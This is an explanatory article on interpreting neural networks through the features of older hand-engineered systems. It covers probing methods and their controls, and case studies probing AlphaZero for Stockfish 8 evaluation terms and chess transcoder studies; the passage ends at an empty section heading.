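# Interpreting neural networks with the features of older hand-engineered systems

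## Hand-made feature lists and how a network is tested for them

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. One approach takes those terms from the hand-engineered systems that neural networks replaced. Programmers chose which quantities these older systems would compute from the input and wrote a rule for each. Training instead adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs are good, and the intermediate quantities the network computes, called activations, have no names. Researchers therefore look for the older system's quantities among the network's activations.

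Traditional chess engines are a familiar example of hand-engineered systems. They search through possible continuations and score the positions they reach with a weighted sum of terms. The material term counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's. A king-safety term might deduct points for each pawn missing in front of the king and for each enemy piece that attacks a square beside it. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, long relied on terms like these.

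Software for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's voltage over time, works similarly. Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike, the QRS complex, followed by a slower bump, the T wave. The program finds the start of the spike and the end of the bump and reports the time between them as the QT interval, which reflects how long the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so a common correction divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. An interval of 400 milliseconds at 75 beats a minute, or 0.8 seconds per beat, becomes about 447 milliseconds. Cardiologists treat a long corrected interval as a warning of dangerous heart rhythms.

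The king-safety score and the QT interval are hand-engineered features, quantities that a written rule computes from the input. An older system's feature vocabulary is the full list of these features that it exposes. Such a list attracts interpreters because every item already has a name and a meaning that experts know. The rules also run on any input, so a researcher can label a million chess positions without asking chess players. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on language models, says that people often struggled to see how combinations of features led to an older system's decision, but at least they understood the features.

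The approach took shape in language research. Engineers used to build language software as a pipeline, in which one program labelled each word's part of speech, another parsed the grammar, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and matched pronouns to the things they refer to (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for these steps in BERT, a language model from Google. They froze BERT's weights, trained small classifiers on its activations for eight labelling tasks, and recorded how much each additional layer improved the score. Averaged over many sentences, the tasks appeared in roughly the old order, with parts of speech earliest and coreference late. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto a place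 and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role had become clear. For many tasks, the scores rose most in layers 1 to 7 of 24, but the classifiers put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20, so the two measures gave different locations. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, concluded that a pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their method, GridLoc, also takes account of word position, training round and random seed. It found stronger regularities than the ordering by layer, and they suggested that depth may be the wrong way to explain BERT.

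### Probes and r²

The small classifiers in the BERT study are probes. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a feature from a network's activations. Write x for an input, h(x) for the list of activations at one layer, and z(x) for the feature's value according to the old rule. A linear probe computes

ẑ(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so as to make the squared difference between ẑ and z small over a set of training inputs. The network itself stays as it was. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs that it has not seen. For a category such as part of speech, the score is usually accuracy; for a number it is usually r², the share of the feature's variance that the probe predicts:

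r² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z̄ is the feature's mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0. If king-safety scores have a variance of 100 and the probe's mean squared error is 30, r² is 0.7. The denominator depends on the test inputs, so the same errors produce a lower r² on a set of quiet positions where king safety hardly varies. This makes it risky to compare r² across datasets.

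A feature is decodable when a probe predicts it well on new inputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering this requires a comparison, and most of the comparisons in use come from three controls.

### Three controls

The raw-input control trains the same kind of probe on the network's input, x. A chess network usually receives the board as zeros and ones that mark which piece is on which square, and the material count is a weighted sum of these numbers. A linear probe on the raw board therefore predicts material perfectly. The network did not have to compute the count, so a perfect score from a probe on a deep layer shows only that the layer has preserved it.

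The untrained-network control keeps the network's architecture but gives it random weights. Random layers still mix their inputs in many ways, and a probe can exploit these mixtures. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model that processes words in context. The probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. When they left the context-processing layers untrained and kept only ELMo's representations of single words, the probe still reached 96.3%, so what ELMo had learned about context added less than one percentage point.

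A probe can also score well by memorising, and the meaningless-target control measures how much of that it can do. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. No language model can have learned these labels in advance, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the gap between the two tasks:

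selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 97.2 on parts of speech and 71.2 on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so the added layer barely improved part-of-speech accuracy but made the probe much better at memorising the random labels. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its part-of-speech accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help.

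Selectivity can also change how two representations compare. With the linear probe, ELMo's second contextual layer reached 96.6% accuracy, barely above the untrained version, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that probes on the untrained layers rely heavily on recognising individual words, which is harder to do from the second layer.

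Most features in chess or cardiology are numbers, and for these researchers often shuffle the target values among the inputs. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports the probe's error reduction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average error on shuffled targets. This test is weaker than it looks because, with squared error, a sensible probe trained on shuffled values learns to guess the mean, which makes the error reduction equal to r². A probe that overfits the shuffled values does worse on new inputs than guessing the mean, which makes the real probe look better by comparison. Hewitt and Liang's version is harder to pass because words recur, so a label memorised in training also helps at test time. Belinkov points out that the idea works poorly for properties of whole sentences, and the same difficulty arises with chess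 positions and heartbeats, which seldom recur exactly.

Recent work still compares probes with controls, but adapts what the controls test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the answer to inflated probe scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will make the model succeed at a task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model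 and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. This kind of control is more useful than a general shuffle because it tests a particular rival explanation.

### Why a network adds no information, and what it adds instead

Behind the raw-input control lies a theorem. The mutual information I(Z; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. The data-processing inequality states that no function c can increase it:

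I(Z; c(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

A network without randomness is such a function, so its activations cannot hold more information about the QT interval than the voltage trace did. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded from this that if no two sentences produce identical activations, a mild assumption for BERT, then the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. An unlimited probe could find in them whatever it could find in the text. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a camera, which nobody credits with having learned to classify images just because a classifier works on its pictures.

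Yet something clearly changes between input and output. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe it by limiting the reader, meaning whatever model has to make the prediction. An encrypted message carries the same information as its plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can predict nothing from it. They fix a set V of permitted models and write H_V for the lowest average prediction loss that any model in the set can achieve. Usable information is then

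I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Decryption increases usable information, and a layer of a neural network can too. If V contains only linear models with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, usable information equals r² times the variance of Y. The r² of a linear probe therefore measures what a linear model can extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that r² can be low even when total information is high, if the representation encodes Y in a highly non-linear form.

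A network can make a feature readable by a linear probe without adding any information about it. For example, chess players care whether the two sides' remaining bishops stand on opposite colours, because such endgames tend to be drawn. Let a be 1 if White's bishop stands on a light square and 0 otherwise, let b be the same for Black, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The feature is 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of a and b predicts it better than its mean does, so a linear probe on the raw input scores r² = 0. The feature equals a + b − 2ab, so once a hidden unit computes the product ab, a linear probe scores 1.

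Researchers disagree about how simple the probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe one can train, since it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. They object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Their own strong probes found that BERT carried at most 12% more information about grammatical relations than a baseline that ignored context. On parts of speech, BERT beat that baseline in only five of eleven languages. They recommended that the field define and study "ease of extraction" instead. A linear probe is better justified for studying what a network has computed, because each unit in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum of activations, so what the probe can extract is close to what the network's next step can extract.

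### Four claims and the evidence for each

It is easy to conclude too much from a good probe score, so it helps to separate four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the last.

The weakest claim is that the feature is decodable. A high score on new inputs is enough to show this if it is well above the score for a meaningless target.

A stronger claim is that the network computes the feature rather than just passing it through from the input. To support this claim, the probe must score higher on the trained network than on both the raw input and an untrained network, as it would for the bishops but could not for material. Scores that rise from layer to layer help locate the computation. If the older system's output was used in the network's training labels (label leakage), finding that system's features inside the network is not an independent discovery.

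The next claim to test is that the network uses the feature to produce its output. Networks often hold information they do not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this came from word vectors inherited from earlier training; with random starting vectors, both scores fell to between 63% and 64%. In an artificial task, they scattered an irrelevant letter at random through half of the strings, and the probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

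A high probe score does not show that a network uses a feature, because probes also find features that the network does not use. Evidence of use has to come from changing the network's representation of the feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Belinkov's review describes two such experiments on language models, with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted activations so that a probe for singular and plural became more accurate, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and erasing the directions they found. A high probe score did not reliably predict a large drop in the model's performance after removal.

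Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds a requirement from the philosophy of cognitive science. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry information about the property and the system must use that information, but it must also be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Harding's example is a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the representation of that word should make the model accept the sentence. Interpreters of a chess network could apply the same test to its mistakes. If it blunders because it misrepresents the king's safety, correcting that representation should improve the move.

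The strongest claim is that the listed features are sufficient to explain the network's output. Probing one feature at a time cannot establish this because it doesn't test for anything missing from the list. Belinkov lists the need to choose properties in advance as one of probing's basic limits. The usual test is a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts the network's output from the hand-engineered features alone. If its r² on new inputs is 0.6, then 40% of the variance in the output depends on something else, or on combinations of the features that the surrogate is too simple to express. Even a high r² doesn't establish sufficiency, because a surrogate can match the output using features that are only correlated with the ones the network uses. Showing sufficiency therefore requires both an accurate surrogate and interventions on the features it relies on.

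### How a confounder produces a good score

A confounder is a different quantity that varies with the feature and can produce a high probe score in its place. Suppose that a chess network keeps track of only one thing about the king, the number A of enemy pieces attacking the squares around it. The old engine's king-safety score F reflects these attacks as well but adds other considerations, such as missing pawns. Rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. Then

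F = 0.9A + e

where e is the part of F unrelated to A and has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The network contains A and nothing about e. The best linear probe for F outputs 0.9A, its error is e, and so

r² = 1 − 0.19/1 = 0.81

A paper could report this as strong evidence that the network has learned king safety, and the usual checks would not reveal the mistake. Attacks depend on which lines other pieces block, so a linear probe on the raw board is likely to do much worse, and a probe on an untrained network probably will too. A probe trained on shuffled scores finds nothing. An intervention is also misleading because the probe has found the direction of A. Pushing activations along that direction changes the output just as a change in king safety should. If the network's output is proportional to A, a surrogate model given only F still predicts 81% of the output's variance. All four claims about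 F therefore appear to have support, although the only true one is that F can be decoded from the network.

The error can be detected using inputs on which F varies but A does not, such as positions with the same number of attackers but different pawns in front of the king. The probe's prediction is the same for all of them, so r² within the group is 0. Another test is to shuffle F among positions with equal A. The control probe trained on the shuffled values also scores 0.81, so selectivity is zero. Both tests require someone to have thought of A. Ravichander and colleagues make the general point that a probe shows only that something correlated with the property is present, not what it is or how many such things there are. Higher scores do narrow the possibilities. A single confounder would need a correlation of about 0.995 with the feature to produce an r² of 0.99, and at that level the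 distinction may matter little in practice.

### Construct validity

The example assumed that F itself was a good measure of the king's safety. That is a separate question of construct validity, a term from psychologists' work on mental tests for the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A probe for a hand-engineered feature involves two steps from a measure to what it is meant to measure, and either can fail.

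One step is to check whether the old feature measures the intended concept. A count of attackers and missing pawns may not measure how much danger the king is in. The QT interval that a program reports may not measure the heart's electrical recovery, since the T wave may fade so gradually that cardiologists disagree about where it ends. Consistent results don't settle the matter, because a program that always places the end of the wave 20 milliseconds late is also perfectly repeatable. Mechanistic Validity, a website on measurement in interpretability, describes a test that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, in which different measures of one concept should agree with each other and measures of different concepts should not. A king-safety score ought to agree with how often attacks on the king succeed, and it should not simply follow the material count.

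The other step, from the old feature to the probe, is the one that fails in the example of the attackers. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives a similar example from linguistics, in which a probe for the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure might succeed because the network tracks sentence length, which tends to increase with depth.

A probe can match an old feature closely and still track the concept poorly, even if the feature tracks the concept fairly well. If the feature correlates 0.7 with the concept and the probe's output correlates 0.9 with the feature (again an r² of 0.81), the correlation between the probe's output and the concept could lie anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.94. At the low end, the probe has mostly captured the old feature's errors. At the high end, the network tracks the concept better than the old rule did, and the probe's apparent errors are partly errors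 in the rule. Because the probe score is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires a measure of the concept that does not depend on the old system, such as the result of the game or what later happened to the patient.

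## AlphaZero and the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and beat Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of the hand-engineered engine. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games and none of Stockfish's scores, so any Stockfish features in its network cannot have come from label leakage. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for these features.

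### The two programs

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network receives the current position and the seven before it as grids of zeros and ones that mark where each kind of piece stands, plus a few facts such as castling rights. After 20 blocks of processing, it outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search uses the policy to choose which continuations to explore and averages the values of the positions it reaches. The network's weights start random. As AlphaZero plays against itself, training moves the policy towards the moves that the search explored most and the value towards the result of the game.

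Stockfish 8 relied entirely on hand-written evaluation, which a neural network has since replaced. For any position, Stockfish 8 can print its score broken down into 13 terms.

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, with adjustments for the squares they stand on |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops |
| Pawns | Pawn structure, including isolated and doubled pawns |
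| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens (four terms) | How well each kind of piece stands, for example a rook on an open file |
| Mobility | How many useful squares the pieces can move to |
| King safety | The pawns sheltering the king and the attacks near it |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces, especially weakly defended ones |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop |
| Space | Safe squares behind a side's central pawns |
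| Total | The overall score |

Each term has one value for the middlegame, one for the endgame and a blend of the two that depends on how many pieces remain. For nine of the terms, Stockfish reports a value for each side and the difference between them. For the other four (material, imbalance, pawns and total), it reports only the difference. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 93 features. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own. Many of these are simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether a side has both its bishops or can capture the enemy queen.

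### Sparse probes on every block

Each block of the network produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on 100,000 positions from human games. With so many activations, an ordinary linear probe can easily fit accidents of the training set, so they penalised large weights. For a numerical feature, the probe minimises

(1/N) Σ (ẑ − z)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

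where N is the number of positions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight stays at exactly zero unless it reduces the error by enough to pay for itself, so the finished probe reads only some of the activations. This limits memorisation, but it also favours certain ways of storing a feature. If a few strong activations carry the feature, the probe can read it cheaply. If thousands of weak ones carry it, the penalty makes it expensive to read, and r² can be low even though an unpenalised probe would do well.

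"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trains a separate probe for each feature at each block, on copies of the network saved at different points in training. It presents the results as what-when-where plots, which are surfaces whose height is the probe's score and whose horizontal axes are depth in the network and training steps. The scores at step zero serve as the untrained-network control, and the scores of probes near the input come close to the raw-input control.

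A weakness of the study is that the training and test sets were split by position rather than by game, so one game could supply positions to both. Two positions from the same game may have nearly the same pawns and pieces even ten moves apart. A probe can then do well on a test position partly because it was fitted to a very similar one.

The effect of having positions from the same game in both the training and test sets depends on how many games the positions came from. If 100,000 training positions came from a million games, a test position would share its game with an average of 0.1 training positions. If they came from 2,000 games, the average would be 50. The overlap would raise scores most for pawn structure, which changes slowly, and least for threats, which can change with every move. Comparisons between blocks are more reliable than the scores themselves because the probes on every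 block used the same split. Assigning whole games to one set or the other would have removed the problem with no real drawback.

The positions also came from human games, whereas AlphaZero trained on its own. Engineers designed Stockfish's terms with positions like the human ones in mind, so a high score on those positions doesn't guarantee an equally high score on the stranger ones AlphaZero reaches in self-play.

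### Which terms the probes found

Stockfish's total score was among the quantities that could be predicted well from AlphaZero's activations. In the trained network, r² rose with depth and exceeded 0.75 from block 10 onwards. It also rose during training, as one would expect if AlphaZero had learned to compute something close to the total score rather than just passing the board position from layer to layer.

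It is harder to tell how much AlphaZero added, because material makes up a large part of Stockfish's total and a linear probe can read material directly from the board. If material alone accounted for 60% of the variance in the total, a probe on the raw input would score at least 0.6, and a score of 0.75 would mean that the network had made at most another 15% of the variance linearly readable. The rise in score from the input to block 10 is therefore better evidence of computation than the peak score.

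Material and imbalance became harder to decode in AlphaZero's late blocks. Since the network's input is a perfect record of the pieces, this shows that the network stops keeping the material count in a form that a sparse linear probe can read. One plausible reason is that the last blocks have to produce a move and an estimate of the result, and the network doesn't need a separate count once that estimate takes material into account. The result therefore doesn't imply that material is unimportant to AlphaZero, though a researcher who probed only the last block could easily conclude that it is.

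Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", which may be right, but accuracy would also fall if the network had used the concepts and then discarded them. Their expert-labelled test set is also small. It covers six concepts with 240 positions, all from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

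Some of Stockfish's terms were hard to find in AlphaZero. Probes for threats had low accuracy, and a few of the custom concepts about pawns never became decodable in any block at any point in training. These failures could mean that AlphaZero has no use for the concepts, that it stores them in a form the probe cannot read, or that Stockfish's rule measures something slightly different from what a strong player would want to know. McGrath and colleagues found clear evidence of such a mismatch when they examined the probe's errors.

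### Positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues compared the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score with the actual score for each position and looked at the largest differences. They say they used the first combination of feature, block and checkpoint they tried, and showed every position beyond a cutoff. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

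Stockfish's evaluation function scores the board as it stands and takes little account of captures that are about to happen. This is usually harmless because the search plays out the available captures until the position is quiet before it relies on the evaluation. For example, if material is level but White can take Black's queen for nothing, the evaluation function may return a score near zero. The search makes the capture first and then evaluates the resulting position, in which White is ahead by the equivalent of about nine pawns.

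AlphaZero has no such step. Its search uses the network to evaluate each new position immediately, whether or not a queen is hanging. The network is trained to predict the result of the game, and the side about to win a queen usually wins, so a useful value must already account for the capture.

So the probe's largest errors occurred where Stockfish's label was a poor measure of who stood better. The label was correct for its original purpose within Stockfish, where another part of the program handles captures. It lost construct validity when McGrath and colleagues used it alone as an assessment of the whole position. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the pattern, even with only 12 positions. Even if White could capture the queen in one position out of ten, the probability that all 12 would allow it by chance is about one in a trillion.

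A few errors of this kind can also lower the overall r². Suppose Stockfish's totals have a standard deviation of 2.5 pawns (a variance of 6.25), and a pending capture makes the prediction miss by 6 pawns in 2% of positions. Those positions add 0.02 × 36 = 0.72 to the mean squared error and lower r² by about 0.12. Researchers can avoid this by testing only on quiet positions, or by labelling each position with Stockfish's score after its search has resolved the captures. With the second option, the label also depends on the search, so they are no longer testing for a purely hand-written feature.

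The outliers also suggest that the probe's r² of 0.75 may mostly reflect a confounder, AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. Although the probe was trained on Stockfish's scores, including those for positions with a hanging queen, its predictions for the outliers were closer to AlphaZero's evaluation. One test would be to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's value output alone. If this worked nearly as well as the probe, the hidden layers would offer little evidence that AlphaZero represents Stockfish's score in particular. The evidence would be stronger if the probe did much better than this baseline among positions with the same value output.

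### Low scores for composite terms

Threats and king safety are composite terms, for which Stockfish's programmers scored several factors and combined the scores with weights that they chose and tuned. McGrath and colleagues point out that such choices are partly subjective. AlphaZero might use the same factors but weight them differently, and the probe would then score poorly even though the network represents the concept well.

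This explanation works only under a condition that is easy to miss. Let a composite term have two components, c₁ and c₂, which are independent and have the same variance, and let the engine add them with equal weights:

F = c₁ + c₂

Suppose first that the network stores each component in its own direction, so that a linear probe can read either one or any weighted sum of the two. The probe can then output c₁ + c₂ and score r² = 1, even if the network later counts c₂ three times as heavily, because the probe's weights are fitted separately. In this case, the network's use of different weights cannot explain a low score.

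They can explain one if the network keeps only its own sum and not the components. Suppose that it stores

G = c₁ + 3c₂

The best that the probe can do is to rescale G, and its score is the squared correlation between F and G:

r² = (1 × 1 + 1 × 3)² / [(1² + 1²)(1² + 3²)] = 16/20 = 0.8

Weighting one component three times as heavily as the other leaves only a fifth of the variance unexplained. Increasing the 3 lowers the score further, but never below 0.5, the score when the network gives c₁ no weight. If the engine weights k components equally and none of the network's weights is negative, the lowest possible score is 1/k. The minimum is higher if the components are positively correlated, as attacks on the king and gaps in its pawn shelter might be. For two components with a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.75.

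Different weights on the components could therefore explain a modest shortfall, but a very low score requires a larger difference. The network might use few of the components, or give some of them the opposite sign.

Another possibility is that the engine's rule isn't a weighted sum. Programmers often square a count or give a bonus only above a threshold, and a linear probe may be unable to reproduce this from the components. For example, suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the engine squares the number, a linear probe that can read only the number itself still scores about 0.92. If the engine instead gives a penalty only when there are four attackers, the same probe scores only 0.5, even though the network has all the information that the rule needs.

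Researchers can tell these explanations apart by probing for the components one at a time. If every component is decodable but the composite is not, the likely cause is a non-linear rule or the probe's penalty, which can limit how many components it reads at once. If a few components are missing, the network may not need them. If only some other weighted sum of the components can be decoded, McGrath and colleagues' explanation is right. Stockfish's printed breakdown is too coarse for this test because it gives one number for all threats. Some of the 116 custom concepts are closer to the right level of detail.

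### Stockfish's terms as an explanation of AlphaZero's value

Besides probing the activations, McGrath and colleagues built surrogate models of AlphaZero's value output.

The simplest surrogate received only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. As AlphaZero trained, the surrogate's weights settled close to the textbook piece values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. AlphaZero was not given these values and was learning to predict the results of games, so the agreement also supports the textbook figures as a rough measure of how much each piece helps to win.

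Another surrogate model predicted AlphaZero's value from Stockfish's evaluation terms. Material contributed most to the prediction early in training, and mobility and king safety became important later. Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that the network first learned what the pieces are worth and later got better at protecting its king.

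Two independent methods give the same order, which is good evidence about how AlphaZero's play developed but weaker evidence about how the network computes its value. A side with more pieces usually also has more mobility, so a regression can shift weight between such terms without predicting much worse. Unlike later steering experiments with Stockfish terms, the surrogate shows only that AlphaZero's value behaves increasingly as though it depended on mobility and king safety.

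### Teaching grandmasters what is not on the list

A list of human concepts cannot reveal what AlphaZero has learned that is not on the list. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find some of this knowledge and teach it to strong players.

They treated a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer, so that its strength in a position with activations z is the product v·z. To find candidates, they used AlphaZero's search. From a given starting position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it considers worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of an inferior one. The method looks for a direction in which the preferred line scores higher throughout:

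v·z⁺ₜ > v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The method picks the direction that satisfies this with the smallest sum of absolute weights, a criterion that serves the same purpose as the penalty in McGrath and colleagues' probes. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. The method doesn't require anyone to label positions or name the concept. Schut and colleagues also tested it on concepts with known labels, including individual Stockfish terms.

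Most directions found in this way are useless. A few inequalities barely constrain thousands of weights, so a direction can satisfy them by chance. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate could be taught to another network. They collected prototypes, positions in which the concept was especially strong, and trained a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, to imitate the stronger version's moves in them. They then checked whether this student chose the stronger version's moves in unseen prototypes more often than a student trained on other positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

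The next filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and on positions from human games, and extracted from each set the main directions in which the activations vary. A concept counted as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

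A concept counts as "new" here if it passes a filter that compares it with positions from human play, not with Stockfish's terms. It could still be an unusual combination of mobility, space and king safety that human players rarely aim for. To find out, researchers would need to predict the concept's strength from the full feature vocabulary, as with any surrogate model. A poor prediction would be evidence that the concept includes something the old list leaves out.

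Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles built from the prototypes. They first solved a set unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions and the lines behind them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never named the concepts or defined them in words, so the players had to infer them from examples. In the version published in PNAS, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report that all four players, each a current or former world champion, did better after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers call the study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

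All four grandmasters improved after the teaching, but that would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance. The study had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The correct answer was AlphaZero's move, so a higher score means closer agreement with AlphaZero. Given how well AlphaZero plays, this probably does reflect better chess, but the study didn't test whether the grandmasters played better games afterwards.

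The experiment that taught the student network is in some ways stronger evidence, because it covered many more concepts and had a comparison group. It shows that a concept's prototypes share something that a network can learn and that improves its choice of move. It doesn't show that AlphaZero itself uses the direction v, since testing that would require intervening on AlphaZero's activations.

### Finding features first and writing the rules afterwards

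McGrath and colleagues also studied AlphaZero without a predefined list of concepts, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites the activations as sums of a small number of recurring patterns. Some patterns were recognisable, such as the squares certain pieces could move to. Work from 2026 does this on a much larger scale with transcoders.

A transcoder imitates one layer of a network in a form that is easier to read. It has far more units than the original layer has dimensions, but allows only a few of them to be active at once. For an input x it computes

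z = Top-K(W₁x + b₁) and ŷ = W₂z + b₂

where Top-K keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes ŷ match the original layer's output. Because so few units are active, each tends to respond to something specific. Researchers then look at the positions and squares where a unit responds most strongly and try to say what they have in common.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied transcoders and a similar method for attention layers to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. After interpreting a unit, they wrote a rule for it and measured the rule's agreement with the unit by precision, the share of the unit's activations for which the rule holds, and recall, the share of cases satisfying the rule in which the unit is active.

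| Unit responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A square with an enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook could give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check that would cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

This reverses McGrath and colleagues' procedure, since the feature comes first and the rule second. The hand-written rule still gives the unit a testable meaning. The rules and units agree perfectly on simple facts about the board and much less closely on tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some units to feature splitting, in which the network divides what people regard as one concept among several more specific units. Someone who started from the concept and searched for a single matching unit would see a unit that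 covers only 11.6% of the cases as a failure. A linear probe works better for split concepts because it can combine several units.

The table lists a selection of units that Lin and colleagues could interpret, so it doesn't show how many they could not. They acknowledge that some units remain obscure. In a blind comparison, three chess players rated how consistently a unit responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder units averaged 4.15, and the network's original neurons averaged 2.05.

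They also changed the units' activity to see whether the network used them. In one position White has a queen move to h7 that gives immediate mate, but the network gives it a probability of only 28.8%. One of the units marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When they switched this unit on at h7, which no rook was defending, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This drop would be expected if the network uses the unit to judge whether a square is defended.

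When Lin and colleagues switched off a unit that detects a White pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect (91.7%), even though the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. They traced this to units involved in defending White's king and queen. The rule for the pawn unit is as simple as any in Stockfish and matches the unit perfectly, but neither the rule nor its perfect score would lead anyone to expect this influence on the move. This is one position, chosen for detailed study, and Lin and colleagues don't say how common such effects are.

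In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players. Many of the features correspond to familiar tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The researchers could interpret some features only after seeing which squares activated them. To avoid cherry-picking, they annotated the first 20 features from each layer, since the features are in arbitrary order. They describe their interpretability results as preliminary. Human concepts are also less surprising in Maia-3 than in AlphaZero, because Maia-3 learned from millions of moves by people who had been taught to look for forks and pins.

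## Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and the network that replaced it

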